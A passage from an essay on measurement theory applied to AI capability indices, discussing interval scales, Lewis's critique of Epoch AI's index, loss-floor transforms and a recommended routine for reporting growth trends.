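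Even a scale that passes the test may not measure what people mean by ability. Ballou describes two students who can each answer two of seven mathematics questions. One still has to learn simple addition and subtraction, while the other still has to learn fractions, algebra and solid geometry. On a Rasch scale, both need the same increase in ability to answer all seven. When Ballou asked 108 faculty members and graduate students which student had more mathematics to learn, 15 said the amounts were equal and 47 chose the student with the harder questions.

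He also shows that the same thing can have two valid interval scales. In a factory, each worker's output is the share of time the worker is on task multiplied by the share of time the machine runs. A measurement theorist who sees only the output would use the logarithm of the worker's share, because logarithms turn the product into a sum. An engineer with a stopwatch would use the share itself. For workers on task 25, 50 and 100 percent of the time, the theorist finds two equal steps, while for the engineer the second step is twice as large as the first. Both scales are valid, and the employer must decide which property matters. The choice between minutes and log-minutes for METR's time horizon is much the same.

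### Objections to a capability axis, and the replies

Lewis's essay applies these doubts to every common measure of AI capability. Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so in theory going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Lewis answers that this spacing comes from assuming a logistic curve. If each benchmark could have its own increasing curve, the data would determine only the order of the models. He also cites Ho and colleagues, on whose index the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found the later step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that sparse early data or the many models released in between could explain the difference.

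In support of the index, Lewis reports that its scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' plain ranks, and he considers the choice of link function a fairly minor problem for the overall picture. The high correlation is reassuring about the broad upward trend, but not about changes in growth. In the yearly series, capability on raw loss correlates at 0.99 with rank, yet its growth falls by half. The same measure also correlates at 0.96 with the logarithm of effective compute at a floor of 1.82, which accelerates. *The Sensitivity of Value-Added Estimates to Test Scoring Decisions* (2025) also found, in 18 education datasets, that different ways of scoring the same answers gave highly correlated scores but often very different estimates of how much schools or teachers had added.

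Ranks would also be a poor measure of progress, because they depend on how often developers release models. Lewis imagines a developer that could release one much better model or divide the same improvement into 100 small releases. The 100 small releases would look like rapid progress on a scale of ranks.

A better reply is that people know more about models' capabilities than their order. Lewis grants that people can often judge which of two gaps is larger, and that capability is closer to linear in the index than in its 250th power. But he holds that an interval scale must match capability almost exactly, which is more than many claims require. The acceleration formula gives the amount of curvature that would reverse a finding, so an analyst needs only good reason to think the true curvature is smaller. Testing predictions can help rule out some curves. In chess ratings, a logistic curve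 replaced the normal one because it better predicted how often weaker players beat stronger ones.

Units with a meaning outside the index avoid part of the dispute. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* favors direct measures such as time horizons, the speed-up that AI gives human workers, and the profits of AI agents. Lewis thinks money may be the least bad choice, since the price customers will pay for a better model shows how much they value the improvement. But revenue also reflects competition, subsidies and how quickly companies adopt a product. Extrapolation also remains risky even with a meaningful unit. One reader of the essay pointed out that, on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years.

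### A routine for reporting growth

An analyst should start by publishing the raw losses or scores, their dates and their likely errors, so that readers can apply their own transforms. The analyst should then estimate growth with at least two transforms that curve differently, such as raw loss and the logarithm of excess loss. For a benchmark index, the analyst can refit the scores with a second link function. The analyst should also test loss floors across the whole range that fits the training runs about equally well, and calculate any percentage or elasticity at several reference losses. Each slope should appear with the lag between developers at fixed levels.

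For the yearly series and its invented rival, the report would look like this:

| Reported result | Value |
|---|---|
| Ranking | Each model is better than the one before |
| Yearly gain in raw loss | Falls from 0.15 to 0.07 nats |
| Change in the yearly log gain from the first year to the last, floors of 1.69 to 1.82 | From a 10 percent fall to a 54 percent rise |
| Percentage growth in the last year, reference losses of 2.20 to 3.00 | 28 to 7 percent |
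| Rival's lag | 12 months at every level |

These results show continued improvement and a constant lead, but they don't show whether progress sped up or slowed down. The analyst should therefore also report the floors at which the answer changes, so that a reader with good evidence for a higher floor can conclude that effective compute grew faster each year.
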